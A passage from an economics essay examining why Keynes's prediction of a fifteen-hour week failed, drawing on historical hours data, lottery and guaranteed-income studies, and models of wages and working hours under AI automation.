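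A more serious problem is that men have more free time than Keynes would have expected mainly because they live longer than he would have expected. Suppose he had foreseen how long men would live and when they would retire, and had still predicted 780 hours of work a year. The same formula would then give about 313,600 hours of leisure and unpaid work, a rise of 82 per cent. Men of 2011 have about 37,000 hours less than that, so his prediction about how people would use their growing wealth still fails.

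The comparison also holds death and retirement rates constant for the men of 1931. Death rates actually fell and retirement rates shifted as these men aged, and the men averaged 9.84 years of retirement, more than twice the 4.66 in the main calculation.

American figures support this reading. Ramey and Francis estimate that people born in 2000 will have 48 per cent more leisure over their lives after the age of 14 than people born in 1890, this time not counting unpaid work as leisure. Most of the increase comes from living longer. Leisure's share of all hours after the age of 14 rose only from 23.5 per cent to 25.6 per cent.

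Crafts suggests that long retirements also help explain why the working week stayed long, since people have to pay for them. A man retiring at 65 in 2011 could expect to live another 18.3 years, compared with 11.4 in 1931, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings for the same yearly income. Working less also became more expensive. A man with a pension of two thirds of his final salary who goes half-time at 55 loses five years' full pay by 65, and his pension is then a third of a full salary lower for the rest of his life. The total cost is 8.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy and 11 at 2011 life expectancy.

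This effect is probably real, but it can't be the whole explanation. People could have paid for longer retirements by retiring later instead. And western Europeans live longer than Americans, yet work fewer hours a year.

### The world since 1800

*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) has the longest and widest record, covering the whole world in 57 countries and regions. It counts all work that enters national accounts, including unpaid work on family farms but not housework. Average hours per worker fell 34 per cent, from about 3,200 a year in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025. Hours per person of working age fell 38 per cent, from 2,100 to 1,300. Over the same period, output per hour rose from about €0.70 to €16 in 2025 prices.

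Andreescu and colleagues conclude that people took 35 to 40 per cent of the rise in productivity as leisure and used the rest to produce more. By that estimate, the world seems to have come a good part of the way towards the future Keynes predicted, so the calculation is worth checking.

One way to estimate how much of the productivity gain people took as shorter hours is to value the hours no longer worked at today's productivity. In 1800 a worker produced €0.70 an hour and worked 3,200 hours, which comes to €2,240 a year. In 2025 a worker produces €16 an hour and works 2,100 hours, which comes to €33,600. If hours had stayed at 3,200, the 2025 figure would be €51,200, a gain of €48,960 over 1800. By working 1,100 fewer hours, people gave up €17,600 of that gain, or 36 per cent.

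Another way is to compare proportional changes. Productivity doubled about four and a half times, while hours fell by about a third, or six tenths of a halving on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 0.6 by 4.5 gives about 13 per cent. This is much lower than the first method's result because that method values every hour given up at €16, including those given up in the nineteenth century, when an hour's work produced a euro or two.

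The published figure is the percentage fall in hours, which matches neither method exactly. The projections for Europe show this, since the "share of productivity gains devoted to extra leisure" between 2025 and 2100 is 34 per cent, the same as the projected fall in hours per person. Over two centuries this measure comes close to the 36 per cent, because output in 1800 was tiny by comparison, but over shorter periods it can mislead. If productivity doubled and hours fell by 10 per cent, the measure would give 10 per cent, but people would have given up 20 per cent of the possible gain. The measure also doesn't depend on how much productivity grew, so a 34 per cent fall in hours would count as 34 per cent of the gains whether productivity had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

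So the claim is reasonable as a rough statement of how much income people now forgo by not working 1800 hours, but it is a poor guide to how far hours fall when productivity rises. A better guide is their estimate that hours fall by about 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in productivity. At that rate, an eightfold rise in productivity cuts hours by about 27 per cent. Going from the British hours of 1931 to 780 a year would require a 68 per cent cut.

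The fall was also concentrated between 1860 and 1980, when, by the same measure, 41 per cent of the world's productivity gains went into shorter hours. The figure was −4 per cent between 1800 and 1860 and −8 per cent after 1980, because hours rose in both periods.

The early figures may be unreliable because most of those from before 1960 come from surveys of manufacturing. Andreescu and colleagues found that hours in manufacturing and in other work moved together after 1960, but they may not have done so in 1800 or 1900. American factory workers in 1900 had much longer weeks than farm workers, so the world figure of 3,200 hours may well be too high, and the fall since then somewhat exaggerated.

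### Three facts to explain

Any explanation of why Keynes was wrong has to fit three facts. The first is that hours per worker fell for more than a century before about 1970. People in industrial countries took part of their growing wealth as free time, so a theory in which people always want more goods and never more leisure can't be right. But the fall was uneven. In the British figures that Crafts uses, annual hours fell 18 per cent between 1911 and 1921, from 2,926 to 2,405, then hardly moved for twenty years. Rising incomes may explain the long trend, but they can't explain that drop, because output per person was lower in 1921 than in 1911.

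In the United States, the working week stopped shrinking after 1970, even though output per hour kept growing. Paid work per person aged 14 and over rose from 20.5 hours a week in 1970 to 23.0 in 2005, by Ramey and Francis's estimates. A cause that was just as strong in 1950 as in 1990 can't explain this change by itself. Friedman blames rising inequality, which slowed the growth of most families' incomes at about the same time.

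The third fact is that working hours differ between rich countries. Andreescu and colleagues find that an hour of work produces almost the same amount in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, about €55 to €60. Output per person is 20 to 30 per cent higher in the United States than in the other three entirely because Americans work more. In OECD figures, the gap in annual hours between American and German workers grew from 216 in 1985 to 465 in 2024, and differences in how the two countries measure hours are unlikely to explain all of that growth.

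Housework accounts for some of the gap, at least for women. In time-use surveys since 2000, women in North America and Oceania did 3.5 hours more market work a week than women in Europe, but only 1.3 hours more work in total, because European women did more at home. For men, the difference was about two hours in both market work and total work. The rest of the gap is hard to attribute to technology, since these countries use much the same machines and produce about as much per hour of work.

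## Why higher pay cuts hours only slowly

When productivity gains reach workers as higher hourly pay, the income effect tends to reduce hours while the substitution effect tends to increase them. Keynes effectively counted only the income effect, because he expected people to run out of things to buy. The substitution effect matters only to people who still have something to spend the money on. A worker who wants nothing else that money can buy won't care whether a free afternoon costs her £80 or £160 in lost pay.

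The Swedish economist Staffan Linder wrote a book about this neglected effect, *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970). Conversable Economist's *When the Time Price of Leisure Rises* (2023) quotes a summary by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that people schedule their time more carefully as wages rise. Travellers to poor countries notice long meals and unhurried conversation, while richer countries have fast food and people walk faster. But hours per worker fell for more than a century, so the income effect was probably the stronger of the two over that period, and Keynes's forecast depends on how much stronger it is.

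### A rule for slowly falling hours

For decades, most macroeconomists assumed that the two effects cancel exactly. In their standard model of how people weigh goods against free time, which King, Plosser and Rebelo set out in 1988, hours stay constant however rich people become. In its simplest version, an extra pound is worth half as much to a worker who already spends twice as much. If her pay doubles and she keeps the same hours, each hour earns twice as many pounds, each worth half as much to her. Another hour of work is therefore worth the same to her as before, and she has no reason to change her hours. The assumption fit post-war America, where hours per adult showed little trend.

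Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours fall by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across countries and over the long run, and argue that post-war America is an exception. Their 2016 working paper of the same title gives the underlying figures. In 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, hours per head of population fell by 0.46 per cent a year. In all the countries with data since 1950, hours per person of working age fell by 0.34 per cent a year. American hours per worker fell by 0.32 per cent a year between 1830 and 2015, but by only 0.21 per cent after 1970. At 0.4 per cent a year, hours take about 175 years to halve. The earliest figures in the 25-country data are extrapolations for every country except Britain, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its steadiness.

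To reproduce the trend, Boppart and Krusell assume that the value of an extra pound falls a little faster as people get richer. Suppose doubling a worker's spending cuts the value of an extra pound to 31 per cent of what it was, instead of 50 per cent. If her pay doubles and she keeps her hours, another hour of work is worth only 62 per cent as much to her as before, so she works less. As she cuts back, she has less to spend, so an extra pound is worth more to her, and the last hour of work is less of a burden. On one reasonable assumption about that burden, she stops cutting back when her hours are about 12 per cent shorter.

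Boppart and Krusell prove that only one family of preferences can combine steady economic growth with hours that fall at a steady rate. A single number, v, sets the rate:

hours next year ÷ hours this year = γ^(−v)

Here γ is the growth factor of productivity, which is 1.02 if productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. Consumption grows by the factor γ^(1−v), so v is roughly the share of productivity growth that people take as free time. In the older standard case, v = 0 and hours never change. If v = 1, people take all of the growth as free time and their consumption stays constant.

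If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.4 per cent a year, then 0.996 = 1.02^(−v), which makes v about 0.2. Worldwide since 1800, hours have fallen by about 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in productivity, which implies a slightly lower v.

### What the rule implies for Keynes's forecast

Full-time workers in the United States averaged about 47 hours a week in 1930. The table shows how an eightfold rise in productivity would change that week at different values of v.

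| v | Weekly hours | Consumption compared with 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (older standard preferences) | 47 | 8 times |
| 0.2 (Boppart and Krusell's estimate) | 31 | 5.3 times |
| 0.55 | 15 | 2.5 times |
| 1 (a fixed idea of enough) | 6 | the same |

With v at 0.2, the week shrinks to 31 hours (47 × 8^(−0.2)), a large reduction, but only half the one Keynes expected. A fifteen-hour week would have needed a v of about 0.55. The estimate is rough, but plausible errors don't change the result much. If hours fall by 0.3 per cent a year instead of 0.4, the week is 34 hours, and if they fall by 0.5 per cent, it is 28.

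Each further cut in hours needs a larger gain in productivity. With v at 0.2, productivity would have to grow about 135-fold to bring weekly hours from 40 today down to 15. That would take almost 250 years at 2 per cent growth a year. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year and all the gains reached workers as higher pay, it would still take about 50 years.

The rule fits Britain well but the United States badly. In Britain, output per person rose a little over fivefold between 1931 and 2011, while annual hours per worker fell from 2,417 to 1,641. If about the same share of people had jobs in both years, output per hour rose about 7.5-fold, and a v of 0.2 predicts 1,615 hours. American productivity rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, so the rule predicts a full-time week of 33 hours by 2007, but it was still 39, which implies a v of only about 0.1.

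### What people do with money they don't have to earn

The long-run trend shows only the net result of the income and substitution effects. Kimball and Shapiro (2008), in *Labor Supply*, observe that lasting changes in pay hardly alter how much people work, and ask whether the two effects are both close to zero or both large. The answer makes little difference to hours as long as growth arrives as higher pay, but it would matter a great deal if AI gave people large incomes that didn't depend on working.

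Lottery prizes help to separate the two effects. A winner is richer but her hourly pay stays the same, so only the income effect acts. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. Some held bank accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, some subscribed to a monthly lottery, and some won a place on a television show where they drew a ticket for a larger prize. People who buy more tickets win more and may differ in other ways, so the researchers compared players only within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize. One group was 1,509 account holders who each won exactly one prize of a certain type in December 1990.

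A Swedish lottery prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced a winner's earnings by roughly 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 per cent of average earnings. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. Winners worked 1.3 hours a week less, and about two in a hundred stopped working. In the 2015 version of the study, the estimated average lifetime response is 0.11, so for each extra krona of unearned income, people earn about a tenth of a krona less over their lives.

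American winners responded more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) matched state lottery prizes to tax records. They compared winners' earnings before and after the prize, and checked the results against people who won in later years (method described in the January 2023 version). Households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Since they also paid about 10 cents less tax on their earnings, they gave up 40 cents of take-home pay and had 60 cents more to spend. For every $100 of prize money, yearly earnings fell by $3.10 in the top quarter of households by income and by $1.30 in the bottom quarter.

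The figures of 11 and 50 cents exaggerate the difference between Sweden and the United States. The Swedish figure is the fall in the winner's take-home pay alone, divided by the whole prize, including money the winner will spend in retirement. The American figure is the fall in the household's pre-tax earnings, divided by the part of the prize the household draws on in a given year. A fairer comparison is the yearly fall in a household's pre-tax earnings per 100 units of prize money, which is about 1.3 units in Sweden, once the spouse's response is included, and 2.3 in the United States.

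Part of the gap seems to reflect a real difference between countries. Golosov and colleagues found smaller responses in Sweden and the Netherlands even when they used comparable measures, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another. An earlier study of Massachusetts lottery winners found a response of only 11 per cent, close to the Swedish one, but Golosov and colleagues show that such studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth. The Swedish response may be smaller because the pension system steers most people to retire at 65. Winning had little effect on when people there retired.

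A monthly payment may be a better guide than a lottery prize to what a government scheme would do, because lottery players choose to gamble and a prize is an unusual kind of income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40 when recruited. From November 2020, two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and paid the other 2,000 $50 a month. The larger payment was about 40 per cent of the average participant's household income.

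According to the January 2026 revision, people who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Leaving out the payments, participants' own incomes were about $1,800 a year lower, and household income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received. Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs and no clear increase in studying. Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024) reprints the abstract of the paper's first version, which reported smaller effects, including a 2.0-point fall in the share working or looking for work. The exact size of the effects is therefore still somewhat uncertain.

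The trial's 28 cents is well below the 50 cents in the American lottery study, perhaps mainly because the trial's participants were poorer. For a prize of the same size, lottery winners in the bottom quarter by income cut their earnings a little over half as much as the average winner. If they spread their prizes over time as other winners did, that comes to about 28 cents per dollar of unearned income, the same as in the trial. The trial's payments also lasted only three years, which gave people a reason to keep jobs they would need afterwards.

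Most other American trials of guaranteed income have paid less, and many found no fall in work. According to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. This suggests that modest payments have small effects. It doesn't disprove the result of Vivalt and colleagues, whose trial was larger than most and could draw on employers' records as well as surveys.

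The American lottery result fits Boppart and Krusell's rule well. In their model of the United States, built with Jonna Olsson, v is 0.19. With the same settings, someone who lives entirely on wages would earn about 46 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, close to the 40-cent drop in take-home pay among American winners. The Swedish result doesn't fit. Cesarini and colleagues calculate that the two effects are both small and nearly cancel, so a lasting rise in pay would barely change hours, which implies a v close to zero.

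Lottery evidence can't determine v on its own, because it doesn't measure the substitution effect. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, based the income effect in their model of AI and employment partly on the same Swedish and American studies. In their main version, the value of extra consumption falls more slowly than consumption rises. If consumption kept pace with wages, people in that version would work slightly longer as they grew richer, the opposite of what Boppart and Krusell predict.

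### Whether the rule explains anything

A sceptic can object that Boppart and Krusell fitted a curve to falling hours and then interpreted the curve as a preference. If hours fall by 0.4 per cent a year, some value of v will always reproduce the fall, and setting v to 0.2 doesn't explain why the income effect is only slightly stronger than the substitution effect. The value would be the same if hours fell slowly because people kept wanting new products, because they competed for houses in good districts or because employers refused to shorten the week.

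Boppart and Krusell reply that the decline is too regular, across too many countries and too long a period, for local circumstances to explain. They accept that institutions affect hours, but think that over a century institutions must respond to what people want. They also cite Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, whose estimates from household data imply a v of 0.184. This figure is better evidence than the long-run trend, because it comes from differences between households and wasn't chosen to match the trend.

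The reply answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't explain why extra money keeps so much of its value as people get richer. It does make it more likely that v describes something real about how people trade pay for time. The rule also doesn't fit differences between people well, since the best-educated Americans, whose pay rose fastest, had the least leisure by 2003. Boppart and Krusell suggest that some people may mind work less and so study and work more, or that high earners may be working more during a few years when their pay is especially high. They admit that the question needs much more research.

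They also need a separate explanation for the United States, and suggest the tax cuts of the Reagan years, the baby boom, women's entry into paid work and the slow growth of typical wages. Slow wage growth fits most naturally, since under the rule a worker whose pay doesn't rise has no reason to cut her hours. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017), in slides also titled *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, combined several such changes in their model and matched American hours from 1960 to 2008 reasonably well. But they had to assume that paid work was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as in 2008, and they didn't explain why the burden fell.

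Other theories can account for some or all of the same decline in hours. *Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) estimates that falling recreation prices explain a large part of it in rich countries. When entertainment gets cheaper, free time becomes more attractive even to someone whose pay hasn't changed. If that is right, higher pay caused less of the decline than Boppart and Krusell attribute to it, and the true v is lower than 0.2.

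Another theory is that people once worked long hours mainly to pay for bare necessities. If a worker needs 20 hours a week to cover them, an eightfold rise in pay cuts that to two and a half hours, but a second eightfold rise cuts it by only about two more. After that, the income and substitution effects cancel, and hours stay flat even if pay keeps rising. Boppart and Krusell doubt that this effect would fade slowly enough to produce such a long, steady decline in hours. But the theory fits the United States since 1970 and Britain since about 1980 better than their own does, though theirs is a better fit for the continuing falls in Germany and Japan.

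If Boppart and Krusell are right that hours will keep falling, the fall may come from a shrinking share of people working rather than a shorter week for everyone. *Labor Supply in the Future* (Krusell, Olsson and Boppart, 2017) predicts this because jobs tend to come with a fixed number of hours. In its projection for the United States, women with young children are the first to leave paid work.

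## Whether human work would still be paid

The usual explanations of long hours, such as the desire for new products or houses in good districts, all assume that employers will pay enough for an extra hour to make it worth working. Employers have paid for work because nearly everything they sell takes human time to make. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that wages have also given most households their claim on what the economy produces. Highly capable AI could weaken both employers' need for human work and households' ability to claim output through wages.

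### Three cases

How long people work depends on what an hour of work pays and on how much income they have without working. Three cases cover most of the possibilities:

- **Rising-wage case.** Machines take over many tasks, but employers still need people for others, and pay per hour rises with output. Most people live on their wages, as they do now.
- **Shared-income case.** Human work brings in little of total income, but most people receive large unearned incomes, perhaps from shares in companies or from the government.
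- **Unshared-income case.** Human work brings in little of total income, and most people have no other income of any size.

The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to human work, can be small without pay being low. Suppose a country produces £100 of output and workers earn £60 of it. If output rises a hundredfold, to £10,000, and the same people earn £120 for the same hours, their pay has doubled while the labour share has fallen from 60 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

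### Pay when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines become able to do tasks that require more of it. In the model, people can do every task, including those machines can't do yet. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

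Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which makes human work less scarce. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later. In one of their examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour. By their formula, the wage climbs to nearly seven times its level without automation by the time machines can do 83 per cent of tasks, then falls back to where it started by the time they can do 91 per cent. By then there are too few tasks that only people can do, so some people work on the same tasks as machines, and employers pay them no more than a machine would cost for the same work.

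Investment can delay or reverse the fall, because more machines make human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and they simulate several versions of it:

- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year for ever. This is the rising-wage case.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task goes. Output afterwards grows by 18 per cent a year. With the numbers they chose, the wage ends up at about 36 per cent of its starting level.
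- If machines quickly take over a large part of human work but some tasks stay out of reach, wages collapse and begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

The collapse in wages may not be permanent, even under full automation. If machines also do the research, technology may improve fast enough to raise wages again. But if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always need people. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but don't combine them in one model.

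Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems more hopeful about pay. He assumes that AI can in principle do all work and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, food and science as examples. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. The economy can grow without more of the other work, which he calls "supplementary" and which may include hospitality and the arts. People may keep some of these jobs because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

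In this economy, a worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that could replace her. If a machine needs £30 of computing to do an hour of her work, nobody will pay her more than £30 for that hour. If machines are already doing that kind of work, an employer will pay her the full £30, because hiring her frees computing worth that much. Supplementary jobs that haven't been automated pay less than the computing to replace the workers would cost, so employers have no reason to automate them.

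Wages therefore stay above zero but stop growing in line with output. Computing power grows while the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would then supply less than a trillion-trillionth of the total computing power.

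Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they once earned. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so their wages can't be lower than they were before AGI.

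Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's wage collapse seem to conflict mostly because they have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages in an AGI economy with wages in an economy without computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation is no lower than it would be if machines did nothing. It is low only compared with what workers earn while machines do many tasks and people are still needed for the rest, which is roughly the situation today.

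The proof therefore offers little reassurance to someone who wants to keep today's wage. It also applies only to total wages, not to each worker's. Restrepo shows that when computing is plentiful and AI learns the last task a group of workers can do, their pay drops immediately. The argument also fails if people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

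Pay can keep rising even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the version of Restrepo's model where AI does scientific research, better technology makes both people and computers more productive. Suppose computing power grows by 20 per cent a year and technology raises the productivity of both by 2 per cent a year. Under his formula, wages then grow by 2 per cent a year and output, in the long run, by about 22 per cent. If labour's share starts at one half, after 35 years hourly pay has doubled and the share is below 0.2 per cent.

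In models of less extreme automation, too, wages can rise while the labour share falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 per cent more AI capital raises wages by about 0.35 per cent and output by about 1.38 per cent, so the labour share falls by about 1 per cent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would still raise average wages today, though perhaps not in every sector. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence that an hour of work has stopped paying, though it does mean that a growing part of income is going to people for what they own.

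### Work that people want from people

In both models, enough machine work can replace any human work. Restrepo defends this even for therapy, asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best were available. But people value some goods, called human-intrinsic goods, partly because a human provides them. For example, a robot might play a concert perfectly and still not satisfy an audience that came to hear a person.

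The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as machine-made goods become cheap, spending will move towards goods and services where human contact is part of what people buy. His model is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because people can eat only so much and spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets than others do on restaurant meals, entertainment and education, which all involve human contact.

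Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21 per cent more. Imas thinks that AI makes an object seem endlessly reproducible, and that human work therefore keeps a premium among people who want what others can't have. He claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will stay at its current level.

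This evidence shows that the premium exists but not how much employment it could support. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in sectors where human contact matters, including education and care. Schools and hospitals employ many of them because no machine can yet do their jobs. Nobody knows how many parents would still pay for a human teacher if a machine taught better for almost nothing.

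The economist Philip Trammell shows how even a mild preference for human work could keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's wellbeing, u, depends on machine-made goods K and human work L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and human work only 1, so people could live very well on machine-made goods alone. But each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. With K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work, one more unit is worth 10e^(−K) and e^(−L) respectively. Prices are proportional to these values, so spending on each good is proportional to its quantity times the value of one more unit. The table holds L at 1 while K grows.

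| Machine-made goods, K | Spending on them, 10Ke^(−K) | Spending on human work, e^(−1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When K rises from 5 to 10, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but their price falls by more than 99 per cent, so people spend far less on them. The amount of human work stays the same, and nearly all spending now goes to it. An hour of work buys about 150 times as many machine-made goods as before.

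Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because human work is not the only thing that will stay scarce. People could also spend their money on natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products. Mining already accounts for 1.2 per cent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 per cent. People and governments will also keep spending on contests such as lawsuits and wars. Enjoying human work also takes time that people could spend on ever better machine-made entertainment.

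His other reason is that inventors keep raising the ceiling, the number 10 in the formula. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors have created cars, phones and much else that no number of horses could replace. On a smaller scale, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent, as rivals introduced new drinks rather than making ever more of the old ones.

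Imas replies that today's billionaires still spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and hand-prepared food. A reader commenting on his essay objected that the rich have favoured human services since the Dark Ages, and that societies have since become hundreds of times richer without spending much on human performers. This is a good objection, because what rich people buy now is a poor guide to what everyone will buy when different products are available. Trammell probably has the stronger argument about the labour share in the very long run, though his historical cases all come from a time when new products took human work to make.

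Trammell takes no position on whether pay per hour will rise. If machines outperform people by more at some tasks than at others, people can gain by specialising in the tasks where the gap is smaller and trading, and wages may well rise. He also thinks wages could fall to zero if machine-made experiences become so good that nobody will spend time on anything else.

### How far automation has gone

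Machines are still well short of full automation, though they are advancing quickly. The best test of whole jobs is probably the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation, and counts how often human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the result. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to that standard in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Anthropic's announcement of its model *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent.

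The rise came partly from better set-ups and partly from better models. In July, a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and the top model could spend up to $150 on each project. The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 each on average, so the model was much cheaper when it succeeded. But it failed about five times out of six, so a client who paid the maximum for every attempt would have spent about $930 per acceptable result. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, that figure would fall to about $360. In Restrepo's terms, the most these freelancers can charge is falling.

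The index covers only work that a client can describe in a brief and receive as files. It leaves out physical work and most of what an employee does over months in one organisation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

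Forecasts of full automation are decades apart. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Korinek and Suh based their 5-year and 20-year scenarios on that estimate. Trammell cites a survey, published in 2025, in which AI researchers gave a median date soon after 2100 for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap arises because Hinton and the researchers were predicting different events, since machines could be able to do every task without having taken over every job. The survey was also conducted before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index, so its median date now looks too late.

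### Hours in each case

None of these wage models predicts working hours. Korinek and Suh assume that people supply the same amount of work whatever it pays, and Restrepo fixes the supply of each skill. Predicting hours requires combining their results with the evidence on how people respond to wages and to unearned income.

In the rising-wage case, hours fall slowly, as they have in the past. If pay grows by 2 per cent a year, Boppart and Krusell's rule implies that a forty-hour week will shrink to about 35½ hours after thirty years. Hours may fall even less if people come to spend most of their money on human-intrinsic goods. A teacher who wants an hour with a human musician must teach for about an hour to pay for it, if their pay is similar, and cheaper machine-made goods don't change that. In Trammell's formula, the value of another hour of human work doesn't depend on K, so if everyone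 had the same skills and the same share of the machines, more machine-made goods would not shorten the working week. The jobs that Imas hopes for would therefore preserve employment partly by keeping working hours long.

In the shared-income case, large unearned incomes could shorten the week much further. A worker who cuts her week from forty hours to fifteen at the same hourly wage gives up 25 hours' pay. The studies of lottery winners and of guaranteed income give a rough idea of how much unearned income would lead her to do so. If she gives up 50 cents of earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income, she needs unearned income equal to 25 ÷ 0.5 = 50 hours' pay a week.

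| Earnings given up per extra dollar of unearned income | Unearned income needed, in hours' pay per week | The same at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents (American lottery winners) | 50 | $1,000 |
| 28 cents (American trial of monthly payments) | 89 | about $1,800 |
| 10 cents (roughly, Swedish lottery winners) | 250 | $5,000 |

The American lottery figure implies that she would need an unearned income somewhat larger than the $800 a week she earned before, while the Swedish figure implies more than six times her old earnings. The studies measure the response differently, which exaggerates the gap, but the range is still wide.

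These calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Most lottery prizes were far too small to replace a salary for life, and the winners lived among people who kept working. If everybody had a large unearned income, more friends would be free on weekday afternoons, which might make time off more attractive. But if everyone worked less, the services people still wanted from other humans would become scarcer and pay better, which would draw some people back to work.

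An economy could provide such incomes without being unimaginably rich. In Korinek and Suh's starting figures, wages make up 66 per cent of income, so if a worker is paid for 40 hours, total output per worker is worth about 61 hours' pay. Giving each worker 50 hours' unearned pay on top of 15 hours' earned pay would take 65 hours' pay per worker, only slightly more than the economy already produces. The Swedish figure would take 265, a little over four times present output. Growth of 18 per cent a year would reach that level in about nine years. Both totals leave out investment and people without jobs, so the real requirement is higher. Even so, the main obstacle in a fully automated economy would be how people divide the income.

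Hours would also depend on the wage. If it fell to 36 per cent of its present level, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, a 50-hour week would pay about $360 instead of $1,000. People would give up less pay for each hour off and have more to live on, so the substitution and income effects would both reduce hours. If wages instead doubled, as they can in Restrepo's model with automated research, the unearned income would also have to double to have the same effect.

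If the income from the machines isn't shared, people who have only their wages can't afford to take much time off. If pay per hour kept rising, they would go on working about as much as they do now, while the owners of the machines grew far richer. If pay collapsed, they would want to work more. If Boppart and Krusell's rule also holds when wages fall, someone whose wage fell to 36 per cent of its present level would want to work 49 hours a week instead of 40.

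People who want to work might not find jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, everyone who wants a job gets one at the going wage, but real employers have to train and supervise new workers and obey minimum-wage laws. If a machine does the same work for less than the legal minimum, nobody will hire a person to do it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models jobs as bundles of tasks that stay with people as long as at least one task still needs a human. In that model, total pay can shrink near full automation because fewer such jobs are left, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

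Average hours per worker and average hours per adult would then diverge. If three of every eight adults worked forty hours a week and the other five had no job, adults would average fifteen hours a week.

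## New wants

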